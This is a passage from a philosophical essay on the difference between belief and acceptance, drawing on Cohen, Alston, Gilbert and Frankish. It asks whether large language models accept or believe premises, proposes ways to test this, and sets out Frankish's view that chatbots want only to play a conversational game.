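0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so you should be nearly certain of each claim and also think that at least one of them is probably false. The author of a careful book is in this position when she stands by every sentence and apologises in the preface for the mistakes that must remain. But if she accepts each of the 100 claims as a premise, she must accept them all together, because their conjunction follows from them. (The figure of 0.37 depends on the claims being independent. Otherwise the probability could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.99, and it is 0 for the 100 lottery tickets of which exactly one must win.)

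In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén concludes that the demands of logic apply to a kind of acceptance and not to belief. He imagines a critic who shows that the claims in an author's book together entail some controversial conclusion. It would be outrageous for the author to reply that she stands by every claim but needn't take a view on the conclusion.

Some philosophers think that degrees of confidence can explain this without any rule about consistency. Suppose that believing something requires a credence above 0.9, and that the author has at least that much confidence in each of three independent claims. Her credence that the conclusion is false can then be no higher than 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, so she can't rationally believe that it is false. Dellsén answers that this works only for short arguments. With 22 claims the limit rises above 0.9, and she could believe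 all 22 along with something that contradicts them. Degrees of confidence also don't explain why she should believe what her claims entail. Two independent claims with a credence of 0.94 each have a joint probability of only about 0.88, which is below the threshold. Dellsén seems right that the critic's argument constrains the author just as strongly when it has more premises, and a commitment to the premises would explain why.

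Such a commitment is risky because someone reasoning from a premise sets aside their doubts about it. Someone who accepts the 100 claims will reason from their conjunction as firmly as from any one of them, even though the conjunction is probably false. This is a good reason to accept claims only for a particular task.

It also means closure can't apply across all of a person's jobs at once. Mosterín describes a toll bridge whose engineer accepts an unrealistically high estimate of future traffic, so that the bridge won't collapse, while its financial manager accepts an unrealistically low one, so that the business won't fail. If one person did both jobs and had to combine everything she accepted, she would have two contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows. Her premises need to be consistent within the steel calculation and within the toll calculation, but not across the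 two.

Language models can also be tested for closure. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counted a model's beliefs as coherent if it endorsed a statement, something that the statement entailed, and the entailment itself. Larger models in the Claude and Mistral families were somewhat more coherent, although the old Claude 1.2 did best of all. This test doesn't help separate acceptance from belief, because a sensible believer would usually make such a short inference too. A longer list of claims would work better. If a tester gives a model 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and asks how likely they are all to be true, it should answer 0.37. If the tester asks it to take the same claims as given and then asks whether they are all true, it should answer yes. A model that hedged the second answer would still be treating the claims as things it was fairly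 confident of.

### Supposing, pretending and assuming

People also act and reason from propositions they don't accept in Cohen's sense. Shah and Velleman point out that supposing or assuming something disposes people to behave as if it were true, much as believing it does. They use "acceptance" for all such attitudes, including belief, so their term is much wider than Cohen's.

The evening before the trial, the lawyer may suppose that he did it and ask how he got past the porter. She concludes only that if he did it, the porter must have seen him. In court, where she accepts that he is innocent, she draws unconditional conclusions and acts on them, for example by asking for his release. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, similarly describes a supposition as sometimes only a tentative positing of a proposition. Mosterín says that mathematicians accept the opposite of what they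 want to prove when they try to derive a contradiction from it. But they use what they derive only to reject the assumption, so it seems better to call this supposing.

Pretence also differs from acceptance, because the pretender behaves as if something were so while believing or accepting that it isn't, and hides this from other people. Mosterín compares pretence to acting on a stage. A lawyer is pretending if she tells her client's mother that he will be home by Friday while making her own plans for a long appeal. A pretender uses another set of premises to decide what to pretend and when to stop.

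Assuming something for a purpose is the attitude closest to acceptance, and the philosopher Michael Bratman treats the two as much the same. In a 1992 paper on practical reasoning, he describes acceptance as what a person takes for granted in a context. In his account, our beliefs form the default background to our decisions, and we adjust that background for the task at hand by adding a premise we don't believe or setting aside one we do. For example, Mosterín considers whether to buy life insurance that will pay him a pension from age 70. To do the sums, he accepts that he will live to 80, though he has no belief that he will die at exactly that age.

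Alston thinks acceptance takes more than this. He imagines the captain of a football defence who thinks that the other side's fullback will probably run up the middle. The captain has to place his players somehow, and Alston says he could do it on a working assumption without accepting that the fullback will run there, which would take a more positive attitude. His other example is a philosopher who accepts that people have free will. She is too impressed by the opposing arguments to feel sure, but she announces free will as her position, defends it against objections and draws consequences from it.

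Cohen's definition seems to cover both the pension example and the philosopher example, because each involves a policy of using a premise. A chatbot can fairly easily do what the pension example requires, since it only has to carry an assumption through some calculations. It is harder to say what would count as a chatbot holding a position of its own, as the philosopher does.

### Is belief only a feeling?

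Alston borrows the distinction between belief and acceptance from Cohen but rejects Cohen's account of belief. He thinks feeling that something is the case is only one of the dispositions a believer has. A believer also tends to say yes when asked whether it is true, to believe what seems to follow from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised on learning that it is false, and to act in ways that would make sense if it were true. Cohen reserves the use of premises for acceptance, so he has to say that people also accept a great many of the things they believe, since they obviously reason from them. Alston thinks a firm belief already includes everything that acceptance could add.

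Other critics doubt that there is any such feeling. Gilbert and Pilchman report two objections in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Raimo Tuomela thinks the supposed feeling amounts to little more than the thought that the proposition is true. Leslie Stevenson gives the example of people who feel that their spouse is in the house even though they know the spouse is dead. These people have the feeling but do not seem to have the belief.

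An example from Mosterín also counts against Cohen. Someone brought up to think that 13 is unlucky may decide that it is a number like any other and still avoid hotel rooms with that number. It is natural to say that he still believes 13 is unlucky, and that his avoiding the rooms shows this. Cohen could reply that an uneasy feeling lies behind the avoidance. But if the man felt nothing and still avoided the rooms, most people would probably say that part of him believed 13 was unlucky.

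Soter keeps the idea that acceptance is voluntary and asks how it might work in the mind. She draws on research into how people regulate their emotions. An angry person can keep from shouting while remaining angry. Soter suggests that people who accept something against their beliefs similarly prevent the belief from having its usual effects on their reasoning and actions, and reorganise those processes. She hopes this will help with cases where someone seems to have a moral reason to believe against the evidence, such as when a friend is accused of a crime. Perhaps we can accept that the friend is innocent even though we can't believe it at will.

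### Could a system without feelings accept?

If belief requires feeling, a system that feels nothing believes nothing, however well it answers questions. Nobody has shown that LLMs have feelings, and many people doubt that they do. But acceptance requires only a policy, so on Cohen's definitions an LLM without feelings might accept a great deal while believing nothing. By contrast, Mosterín reports that Cohen thinks animals and infants can believe but can't accept, because acceptance has to be put into words, if only silently.

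Gilbert and Pilchman note that Cohen thought his distinction would help us understand artificial intelligence, as well as animals and infants. His remarks on organisations suggest how. He says that organisations typically engage in "accepting premises or pursuing goals, not in experiencing beliefs or desires", because they can put what they accept into language and because nothing acts on them chemically or physiologically to produce feelings. Both reasons apply equally well to an LLM.

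Alston's account gives a similar result for a different reason. He thinks that accepting something produces a state with the same dispositions as belief, apart from the feeling. An LLM that gave the right answers, drew the right inferences and, as an agent, acted accordingly would have those dispositions without the feeling, so it would seem to accept everything it had learned. But Alston also requires acceptance to begin with a voluntary act, and nothing in the way a model learns that Paris is the capital of France resembles one.

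On Soter's account, an LLM without beliefs couldn't accept anything, because acceptance works by holding back a belief. Anyone who wants to say that LLMs accept things but don't believe them needs something closer to Cohen's account, on which a policy of taking something as a premise is enough for acceptance.

### Giving a model a false premise

The toll bridge suggests a practical test. Suppose a model has seen surveys that make 20,000 vehicles a day the best forecast. A user asks it to take 40,000 as given when calculating how much steel the bridge needs, and 10,000 when calculating toll income. A model that accepts these figures in Cohen's sense should use 40,000 in every part of the steel calculation, including parts the user didn't mention, such as how often to resurface the road. It should switch to 10,000 for the tolls. If someone asks how many vehicles will really cross, it should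 answer 20,000 and then keep using the other figures for the two calculations.

Slocum and colleagues came close to running this test when they told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model gave up the fact when told to examine its reasoning, but that doesn't count against acceptance, because the bridge-builder would also admit that 40,000 was too high. Acceptance depends on whether the model went back to using the false fact afterwards in the task that called for it.

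Soter's account suggests looking inside the model as well. If a model uses 40,000 as a premise without believing it, a probe should still show that the model represents the figure as false while its calculations depend on that figure. Ordinary probes mostly failed to show this in the models that Slocum and colleagues prompted, but those prompts contained persuasive arguments for the false facts, so the models may have come to believe them. Researchers would need to compare such prompts with a plain instruction to take the fact as given.

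Smolin and Wilder provide evidence on a related ability. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, such as whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease, and made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief for each case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the other answers well.

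Some of the decision requests included the stakes. If missing the disease is twice as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to order the test whenever the probability of disease is above one third. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. A model with a credence of 0.4 should order the test under the first instruction but not the second. Smolin and Wilder could predict the best models' decisions quite accurately, even for kinds of instruction they had left out when fitting their method. So these models can act differently as the stakes change while their degree of belief stays the same, much as the engineer and the financial manager can act differently while sharing one vague opinion about traffic.

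Ordering a test at a credence of 0.4 doesn't require accepting that the patient is ill, though. The model can decide from the probability and the consequences of each option. A doctor who accepted that the patient was ill would reason from that premise, for instance when choosing a treatment and advising against certain painkillers. Some Bayesians think an ideal reasoner would never need to accept anything, because she could use all her probabilities in every calculation. People can't do this, and whether AI agents do it or work from fixed premises depends on how they use their written reasoning.

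### Playing a part

Besides his argument about when the word "belief" is appropriate, Murray Shanahan has proposed that we think of a chatbot as a role-player. When it writes "I think", we can treat this as a character's line in a play, without attributing the thought to the system behind the character. Shanahan also holds that a chatbot that doesn't inhabit our world can't fully take part in what he calls the "human language game of truth".

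Role-play might seem to rule out acceptance. The lawyer in a play accepts that the client is innocent, but the actress playing her accepts only that the script calls for certain lines. If the theatre catches fire, she will stop her closing speech and leave. On this view, role-play is a kind of pretence, and the actress's own premises are not part of the role.

Some of what chatbots do fits Cohen's notion of acceptance well. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, Gemini almost always dropped its role as a secret agent when told that it could stop role-playing, so it evidently kept a standpoint outside the role. It was much harder to get Gemini to drop its claim to be Qwen.

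If the helpful assistant is itself just another character, it is hard to say what the system relies on when it steps out of that character. Pretending requires relying on something other than the pretence. If a system relied on nothing else, its "pretence" that a premise was true would guide all its work in that context, which is how Cohen describes acceptance.

The comparison with the theatre is even weaker for AI agents. An actor on stage only pretends to buy a ticket to Berdychiv, but if an agent playing a cheerful travel clerk buys a real one, whatever premise it used about the town has guided a real purchase.

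### Whose policy is it?

When a user tells a model to take a figure as given, it isn't clear that the model has adopted a policy. Perhaps the user has a policy and the model carries it out. Cohen's phrase "to have or adopt" seems to allow for having a policy without having adopted it, but he also insists that acceptance is voluntary. Gilbert and Pilchman infer from this that an acceptance must come from the will of whoever holds it. Nobody can accept something on another's behalf without special authority.

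A person can accept something even when instructed to. A junior lawyer whose boss hands her a case accepts the client's innocence when she takes the case on, even though the idea wasn't hers. Acceptance doesn't require many options either. Alston says that the captain of the defence couldn't have accepted that the quarterback would run in the wrong direction, but he could have held back from accepting anything. A spreadsheet that applies a tax rate of 20% has no such choice, and nobody would say that it accepts the rate.

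Models reject some premises. A chatbot will accept as a premise that Balzac married in Paris if the user is planning a novel, but ideally it will refuse to accept that a lethal dose is safe if the user is about to swallow it. Training produced both responses, so a sceptic can say that the developer made the choice. The sceptic would then have to explain why the junior lawyer's choices are still her own even though her schooling shaped them.

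Gilbert and Pilchman's account of personal commitments offers a more useful test. Someone who commits herself by her own decision can end the commitment by changing her mind. Suppose an operator tells an agent to treat a supplier's stock figures as correct, and the agent then learns that the warehouse is empty. If the agent stops using the figures and tells the operator why, it has at least some control over the policy. If it keeps ordering from the warehouse until the operator changes the prompt, the policy is better described as the operator's.

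### Groups that accept without believing

Philosophers have had a similar argument about groups, again beginning with Cohen. If belief requires feeling, and a committee has no feelings of its own, then a committee can't believe anything. Cohen thought that when people talk about what a nation believes, they are usually describing figuratively what most of its members or official representatives believe. Gilbert and Pilchman think this can't be right. For example, Joe says "Lovely day!" to Karen to be pleasant, and Karen agrees in order to be agreeable. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems correct, whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather.

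In Gilbert's explanation, Joe and Karen have jointly committed themselves to speaking and acting like a single believer. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each may rebuke the other for contradicting it. Her critics, known as rejectionists, agree that such commitments exist but classify them as acceptance, not belief. They argue that a group can choose its view, and can do so for practical reasons, while neither is possible with a belief.

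Gilbert replies with the case of six strangers in a railway compartment. One of them says it is too stuffy, and the rest murmur agreement. On her theory, they now have a collective view, and having it makes them a group. Since the group didn't exist beforehand, it can't have willed the view into being, so the view isn't an acceptance.

The same difficulty arises for a chatbot's characters. Suppose a system prompt creates a defence lawyer named Ruth who takes her client's innocence as given. If the believer or accepter is the character, as Keeling and Street's view of characters would suggest, then Ruth, like the strangers on the train, can't have chosen her premise, because she didn't exist until the prompt gave it to her. If the user asks her an hour later to take it as given that the porter was asleep, she already exists, so it at least makes sense to ask whether she adopts that premise.

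The rejectionists' other claim, that a group's view can't be belief, also faces an objection. Gilbert gives the example of a couple, Fran and Trudy, who agree that they need to believe as a couple that their future is bright. Gilbert says they don't yet have the belief until they make a further commitment, for instance by one saying that their future is bright and the other agreeing. Raul Hakli answers that this last step requires nothing special, so they can form the view at will after all. Gilbert and Pilchman leave the matter open. They point out that a group's view could be neither belief nor acceptance, because philosophers developed both concepts by thinking about individual people. They recommend studying groups in their own right, and then asking what groups and individuals have in common as believers.

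That advice is sensible for LLMs too, but groups are a weaker precedent than they seem. When a committee accepts a budget forecast, each member has chosen to go along with it and can object if it starts to look foolish. An LLM has no members, and if nothing in it can choose to go along with a premise or object to it, Cohen's treatment of organisations gives little reason to say that the system accepts anything.

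## Frankish's two levels of belief

If accepting a proposition means having a policy, we need to explain what a person's having that policy consists in and why she sticks to it when it becomes inconvenient. Keith Frankish thinks her ordinary beliefs and desires explain both, because some of them are about her own commitments. Frankish (1998) called the resulting states "virtual beliefs" and argued that forming them typically involves language. In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), he built on this idea to develop a theory that people have two kinds of belief.

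### One word for two kinds of state

Suppose a woman drives home along a road she knows well and brakes before a sharp bend. She believes the bend is sharp, or she wouldn't brake, but she never decided to believe it, and she may be thinking about supper. Her confidence shows in how hard she brakes, and a horse that knew the road might slow down there too. A year later she wonders whether to let her son cycle to school. She thinks about the bend, concludes in words that it is too dangerous for a child, and from then on treats the matter as settled.

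In both cases we would say that she believes something about the bend. According to Frankish, most philosophers assume that "believes" refers to the same kind of state each time, so that a conscious belief is just an ordinary belief that has become active, or one that the person knows she has. He calls this the unity of belief assumption and rejects it. In everyday life we mostly want to explain and predict what people do, and we wouldn't need separate words for two states that were similar enough for that purpose. Psychologists similarly kept the ordinary word "memory" but had to distinguish memory for events from memory for skills, among other kinds.

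Frankish thinks there are two kinds of belief, which differ in whether they are conscious, whether they come in degrees, how they form and whether they involve language. Basic belief, like the driver's belief as she brakes, is unconscious and graded. It forms passively and doesn't require language. Superbelief, like her conclusion about the school run, is conscious and all or nothing. She forms it actively, usually in language.

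Frankish adopts a shallow theory of basic belief, much like Dennett's, so the driver's belief about the bend is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. Superbeliefs are closer to beliefs as deep theorists describe them, since a person can acquire them, call them to mind and give them up one at a time. But Frankish doesn't think they are separate items in the brain.

The theory faces what Frankish calls the Bayesian challenge. In *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* (2009), he observes that we explain people's actions sometimes by how confident they are of something and sometimes by what they simply think. Yet if the driver's degrees of confidence and the strengths of her desires already determine whether she should let the boy cycle, simply believing that the bend is too dangerous seems to play no further role.

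### From acceptance to superbelief

Frankish begins with Cohen's definition of acceptance as a policy of using a proposition as a premise. In *The premising machine*, a chapter of the book, Frankish (2004) stresses that this is a commitment to behave in a certain way. Much of the behaviour is mental. The driver has committed herself to bringing the danger to mind when it matters, working out what follows from it, and acting on the result.

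In *Superbelief and the supermind*, Frankish (2004) counts a premising policy as a superbelief only if it is open-ended, meaning that the person uses the premise in any truth-seeking reasoning to which it is relevant. The person may still set the premise aside to write a story or to suppose the opposite for the sake of argument. Ally, his version of the familiar lawyer, has only a "professional belief" in her client's innocence, because her policy applies only at work.

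She must also be highly confident that the premise is true. A gambler might plan his whole year on the premise that his horse will win, because it keeps his spirits up, although he thinks the horse has little chance. His policy is open-ended, but the confidence condition excludes him, since we wouldn't say that he believes the horse will win.

This condition also limits how far people can believe what they choose. In *Deciding to Believe Again* (2007), Frankish argues that we can form beliefs directly. He allows that this may commit him to a weak version of the claim that we can believe at will, but he thinks the strong version couldn't be true. His definition of superbelief suggests why, since a gambler offered £1,000 to believe in his horse could adopt the premise on the spot but couldn't make himself confident of it.

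Frankish later put more weight on a person's reasons for accepting something. *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances* (2011) suggests that some delusions are acceptances and not beliefs. A man might insist that an impostor has replaced his wife because this meets some emotional need, whatever the evidence. The test of motive usually gives the same answer as the test of confidence, but not always. A widow may find comfort in the premise that her husband died without pain, and also be highly confident that he did. She has a superbelief by the test of confidence, but by the test of motive the answer depends on which reason sustains her acceptance. Frankish accepts that there may be no answer in mixed cases.

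Requiring high confidence also brings back the problem of the careful author who is nearly certain of each claim in her book but not of all of them together. Her superbeliefs are policies that commit her to the conjunction, but she isn't confident enough of it to superbelieve it. Frankish has no solution. He thinks we have to live with the tension because we make incompatible demands on a rational believer.

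Finally, Frankish holds that having a premising policy consists in having basic beliefs and desires about the policy itself. Similarly, a person is on a diet because he thinks he has undertaken to eat less, wants to stick to it, and so tends to refuse cake. Frankish calls this relation realisation, and says that the supermind (the level of superbeliefs and conscious reasoning) is realised in the basic mind.

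### Avoiding monosodium glutamate

Suppose Nadia often gets a headache after eating instant noodles. She becomes wary of them without putting anything into words, much as a rat avoids a food that has made it ill. At this stage she has a rather vague basic belief that something about the noodles is bad for her.

Then she reads about monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, thinks over what she has been eating, and decides that it gives her headaches. (She may be wrong, but that doesn't matter here.) She also decides to avoid headaches while she has exams. Frankish treats desires like beliefs, so this conscious goal is a policy too. The next day she picks up a tin of tomato soup and sees monosodium glutamate on the label. She reasons that the soup contains it, that it gives her headaches, and that she has an exam tomorrow. She then puts the tin back, which her wariness of noodles alone would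 not have led her to do.

The basic-level explanation is that she is confident she has made up her mind about monosodium glutamate, wants to act on what she has decided, and believes that this means putting the tin back. She doesn't have to think any of this consciously in the shop.

In an invented example of how a commitment could make a difference, the soup appeals to Nadia with a strength of 5, and her dislike of headaches has a strength of 4. Her credence that the soup would give her a headache is 0.9, so the risk counts 3.6 against buying it. Her desire to keep to her decisions has a strength of 2, which she weights by her confidence that she did decide.

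| Nadia's situation | For the soup | Risk of a headache | Her commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hasn't made up her mind | 5 | 3.6 | 0 | She buys it |
| She has, and is 90% sure that she did | 5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | She puts it back |
| She has, but is only 50% sure that she did | 5 | 3.6 | 1.0 | She buys it |
| She has, and is 90% sure, but she is very hungry | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | She buys it |

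This is the core of Frankish's answer to the Bayesian challenge. In the first two cases Nadia is equally confident that the soup would give her a headache, but making up her mind has given her a desire to keep to what she decided. Her superbelief affects what she does because it consists in attitudes that a Bayesian would already have to include. So "she put it back because she thinks monosodium glutamate gives her headaches" and "she put it back because she wanted to keep to what she had decided" are compatible, just as music can slow down both because the orchestra slows down and because its players do.

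When Nadia's hunger is the stronger desire, she acts against her considered view. Hutto (2007), in a review of *Mind and Supermind*, points out that on Frankish's theory such weakness of will breaks no rule at the basic level, since she still does what her basic beliefs and desires favour most. Frankish treats self-deception similarly. If Nadia loves noodles so much that she avoids drawing the obvious conclusion about them, her desire not to know has outweighed her desire to reason properly from her premises.

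The levels can also influence each other. After a few months Nadia may walk past the noodles out of habit, because her decision has produced a basic belief with much the same content. If it doesn't, the two levels may conflict for years. Frankish suggests that they conflict in this way when someone sincerely says that all people are equal but still treats some of them worse.

### How this differs from an opinion

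Nadia's state resembles an opinion in Dennett's sense, since she settled on a sentence and has stuck to it. But she is committed to thinking and shopping in line with that sentence as well as to asserting it. Frankish complains that Dennett treats opinion as peripheral, with no direct part in reasoning or action. In his paper on LLMs, Frankish says that we also use the sentences we collect as premises when something important depends on the answer.

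Frankish uses this commitment to explain why we usually take people's word for what they believe, even though their behaviour is independent evidence. If Nadia sincerely says she believes that monosodium glutamate gives her headaches, she commits herself, or renews her commitment, just by saying so. She isn't reporting something she has noticed about herself. She has no such authority over her basic beliefs, which a friend who watches her eat might know better than she does.

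Toribio is not convinced that Frankish's theory goes far beyond Dennett's work. Dennett also has a theory of consciousness, in which the conscious mind is a "Joycean machine", named after the stream of thought in James Joyce's novels. It is a virtual machine, like an operating system, and does roughly one thing at a time while running on a brain that does many things at once. Frankish argues that this model can't explain conscious reasoning, lasting conscious beliefs, or how conscious thought affects action. Toribio finds these claims contentious and says they needed much more discussion. In her view, Frankish mainly adds a set of skills for thinking about our own inner sentences, which let us take attitudes towards them and use them in chains of reasoning.

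That addition seems important, even if it is the only one. Words can run through Nadia's mind in the shop without her relying on them, as the words of a soup jingle do. If she uses a sentence as a premise, she has to treat it differently from the jingle.

### Fast and slow thinking

Since the 1970s, many psychologists have distinguished two types of thinking. Type 1 is typically fast, automatic and unconscious, while Type 2 is slow, controlled and conscious. Frankish (2021), in *Technology & the Human Minds*, reviews the evidence for this distinction. When experimenters hurry people through reasoning problems, people give more of the answers that feel right but are wrong, rather than answering at random. People who do better on tests of general intelligence are more likely to reach the correct answers. Brain imaging also shows somewhat different areas active during each type of thinking.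 Some psychologists attribute the two types to separate mental systems, System 1 and System 2.

Basic belief and superbelief match this division well. Frankish noticed the similarity when he wrote *Mind and Supermind*, but he chose to argue from everyday ways of explaining behaviour rather than from the experiments. He later used his theory to reinterpret the psychology.

In *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, Frankish (2013) asks what essentially distinguishes Type 1 from Type 2 thinking. The psychologist Jonathan Evans answers that Type 2 thinking uses working memory, the small store of information we can hold in mind at once. Keith Stanovich answers that it lets us imagine situations without confusing them with reality. Frankish himself proposes that Type 2 thinking is something a person does for a reason, like singing, whereas Type 1 thinking is something that goes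 on inside her, like her heart pumping blood.

Long division shows how the two could fit together. To divide 1,372 by 7, you ask how many sevens there are in 13, write down 1 and carry the remaining 6 to make 67, then ask how many sevens there are in that. You choose to ask these questions and write down the answers, but the knowledge that nine sevens are 63 simply comes to you. According to Frankish, thinking in words works the same way. You put a question to yourself, the parts of the brain that understand speech process it much as if somebody else had asked it, and an answer may come to mind that you can use in the next step. Saying something to yourself can also lead you to form a belief or, if it is an instruction, to act.

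This explains why System 2 thinking is slow, since each step needs a round of fast thinking, and why it goes one step at a time, since you can rehearse only one utterance at a time. It also means System 2 needn't be a separate part of the brain. Frankish describes it as a set of learned habits for prompting yourself. Children first get such prompts from adults, then talk themselves through tasks aloud, and eventually do it silently.

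The experiments support this picture of reasoning more strongly than they support two kinds of belief. People could reach answers in two ways while drawing on a single stock of beliefs, and Frankish accepts that slow thinking relies on knowledge that fast thinking can use too. A superbelief also involves a lasting commitment, which hurried reasoning problems don't test. A more informative experiment would compare people who are equally confident of a claim, only some of whom have made up their minds about it. Frankish's theory predicts that those who have made up their minds would act on the claim more consistently when tempted not to.

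### Do the properties go together?

Toribio questions whether all conscious beliefs are all or nothing and all unconscious ones graded, and thinks Frankish draws the division too sharply. There seem to be exceptions in both directions. Someone reading a detective story can feel her suspicion of the butler weaken when he produces an alibi and grow again when she spots a hole in it. And if a man pats his pocket as he leaves the house, we just say he thinks his keys are there, without asking how strongly he thinks so.

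Frankish replied to a similar objection from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti in his paper on delusions. He claims that we use "belief" for both dispositions and commitments, and that dispositions happen to be graded and unconscious while commitments happen to be conscious and all or nothing. He doesn't claim that these properties must go together. He also distinguishes two senses in which a state can be graded. Nadia may be more or less firmly committed to her view of monosodium glutamate, but either she has made up her mind or she hasn't. A degree of confidence, by contrast, can take any value from 0 to 1, and no particular value marks a similar divide.

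This deals with firm and wavering commitments, but the reader of the detective story hasn't committed herself to anything yet. Frankish could say that she has a series of all-or-nothing beliefs about how likely the butler is to be guilty. The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes a similar view of confidence in general. In *Belief and Knowledge*, he argues that apparently graded beliefs are better explained as beliefs and judgements that contain a rough representation of how likely something is, like a position on a dial. He cites evidence that almost every animal species researchers have studied has such representations. If he is right, the butler case is no problem for Frankish, but basic beliefs don't come in degrees either, so he loses one of the main contrasts between the two kinds of belief.

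Toribio also complains that Frankish never explains how to understand realisation. He could have done without it by following the psychologists who give fast and slow thinking separate systems in the brain. She thinks he wants to protect everyday psychology from neuroscience. In everyday psychology, we assume that people can gain or lose a single belief. If this required the brain to store each belief separately, and brains turned out not to, we would have to conclude that nobody has such beliefs. Commitments avoid this problem because we can separate them however the brain stores information. For example, Nadia can reverse her decision about monosodium glutamate without changing her decision to learn Polish.

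That is a reason to want the theory to be true, but it doesn't explain how the theory works. In his later work on inner speech, Frankish partly fills this gap by describing how a basic mind could produce conscious reasoning one prompt at a time. He says less about how a conclusion becomes a lasting commitment.

### Beliefs about one's own policies

Hutto objects to Frankish's account of basic belief. To have her superbelief, Nadia needs basic beliefs about her own premising policies. These are sophisticated, because she has to represent herself as committed to a claim, which is a thought about a thought. Yet Frankish treats basic beliefs merely as dispositions to behave. Hutto points out that we also find it useful to credit animals, and sometimes inanimate things, with beliefs in this thin sense, and he doubts that such talk describes how their minds really work. The same may be true of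 our own basic minds, in which case it is unclear what a superbelief consists in. Hutto concludes that the account needs a basic mind that really represents its own policies, which is a much stronger claim than Frankish wanted to make.

Frankish anticipates part of this by allowing readers who dislike his thin account of basic belief to substitute any other they prefer. He chose the thin one because it made his task hardest. If dispositions are enough to realise a supermind, anything richer will be too. Hutto knows about this offer but thinks it doesn't help, because any substitute would still have to include the beliefs about policies.

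A follower of Dennett can fairly reply to Hutto that, on a shallow theory, Nadia really does have beliefs about her commitment. She checks labels, corrects herself when she forgets, and would think again if a doctor told her she was wrong. Nobody could predict all this without taking the commitment into account. The reply won't persuade anyone who rejects shallow theories. It also qualifies the claim that basic belief needs no language. Rats have no beliefs about premising policies, so some human basic beliefs are probably available only to creatures that can talk, even if having them doesn't consist in using words.

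Carruthers accepts much of Frankish's account of making up one's mind, but he would say that Nadia, like his juror, often ends up with an intention. He sees two ways her decision could lead her to put the soup back. Seeing the label might trigger an intention to act as if monosodium glutamate gives her headaches. An intention isn't a belief, because we change our actions to fit our intentions but change our beliefs to fit the facts. Or she might remember having made up her mind, infer that she believes monosodium glutamate gives her headaches, and act accordingly because she likes to be consistent. In that case, her belief is about herself.

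Frankish's requirement of high confidence weakens this objection. If Nadia ate a bowl of monosodium glutamate under medical supervision and felt fine, she would presumably drop her policy, as she would drop a belief. An intention to run every morning doesn't depend in that way on a claim being true. Carruthers could answer that her confidence is the belief and the policy is still an intention. He and Frankish would then agree about what is going on in Nadia's mind and differ mainly over which part to call a belief.

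On either view, Nadia's reasoning in the shop would have no effect without the attitudes underneath it. If she forgot each decision as soon as she made it, or didn't care whether she kept to it, she could still tell herself that monosodium glutamate gave her headaches, and even work out what followed about the soup. But she would have no policy, and so no superbelief. To have a superbelief, any other system must also be able to commit itself to a premise, keep track of having done so, and want to honour the commitment strongly enough to act on it when something else is more tempting.

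Frankish says that trying to build an artificial reflective mind directly would be like writing an operating system with no hardware to run it on. He would start with artificial creatures that had goals, social instincts and some way to communicate, and hope that they learned to prompt one another and then themselves. He thinks engineering alone probably wouldn't be enough, and that people would have to teach the creatures through a long childhood.

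## Frankish's argument that chatbots believe much and want only one thing

Engineers built chatbots in the opposite order. They began with language, and the systems had no goals, social instincts or childhood to build on. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish argues that a chatbot has a vast number of beliefs but only one desire, to play a kind of conversational game. He also argues that it has the machinery for explicit reasoning but lacks the more basic mind that people use to run that machinery. He calls LLMs "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means relating to wanting.

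### Why would a chatbot say anything?

Frankish remarks that he might believe he was in mortal danger and do nothing about it if he didn't want to stay alive. He credits ChatGPT with millions of beliefs, so he also needs to explain what it wants when it answers a question.

People usually talk because they want to have some effect on a listener. If you tell a man that his hat is on fire, you want him to know it, and probably to take the hat off. Frankish argues that LLMs have no such communicative desires:

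1. The intentional stance credits a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs.
2. Our needs come from our being living things that have to keep ourselves going and reproduce. We want to communicate because we can't meet those needs without other people's cooperation.
3. An LLM doesn't maintain or reproduce itself, isn't a social creature, and doesn't change its inner structure in response to its conversations.
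4. So informing, advising or comforting people would meet no need of an LLM's, and there is no reason to credit it with wanting to do these things.

Chatbots seem to want to help, which Frankish attributes to their design and training. The network learned from text that people wrote to inform, warn and persuade one another, and the software gives it the whole conversation so far each time the user writes. He takes the same view of companion apps such as Replika, which collect information about each user. The apps may have beliefs about their users, but he sees no reason to think the apps want to communicate with them. He calls this his default position until someone offers a strong argument against it.

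This leaves Frankish with a puzzle. We predict what a chatbot will say by treating it as speaking for a reason, but he has just ruled out the usual reasons. Nobody says things just for the sake of it. Even small talk has a purpose, such as being polite.

A chess computer raises the same puzzle. To play against one, you have to consider what it is trying to do, such as capture your bishop. But it doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time, as people do. Frankish thinks the simplest motive to ascribe to it is a desire to play chess. On his view, it makes each move because it wants to play and believes the move is a good one. This desire is a pattern in the computer's moves. The computer needn't think about how much it loves chess, and no component need store the desire. He proposes that LLMs have a similar desire.

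### The rules of the chat game

In what Frankish calls the chat game, a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He explains cooperation using four maxims from the British philosopher Paul Grice. If the text asks where Balzac was married, they work like this:

- **Quantity:** say as much as the question calls for, which is probably the town and not the history of its churches.
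- **Quality:** say "Berdychiv" only if it is true or well supported.
- **Relation:** keep to the wedding and leave out Balzac's debts.
- **Manner:** put the answer clearly.

Instructions can change the rules for a session. If a user asks for a story, the replies no longer have to be true, and if she asks for verse, the maxim of manner changes.

Nobody programmed these rules into an LLM. Frankish compares it to a network that has learned to predict the next move in chess from the records of millions of games, by players of every standard. Such a network might play fairly well but would sometimes make an illegal move. LLMs also sometimes break the maxims, especially the maxim of quality. The second stage of training, in which people rate the replies, makes the model better at conversation.

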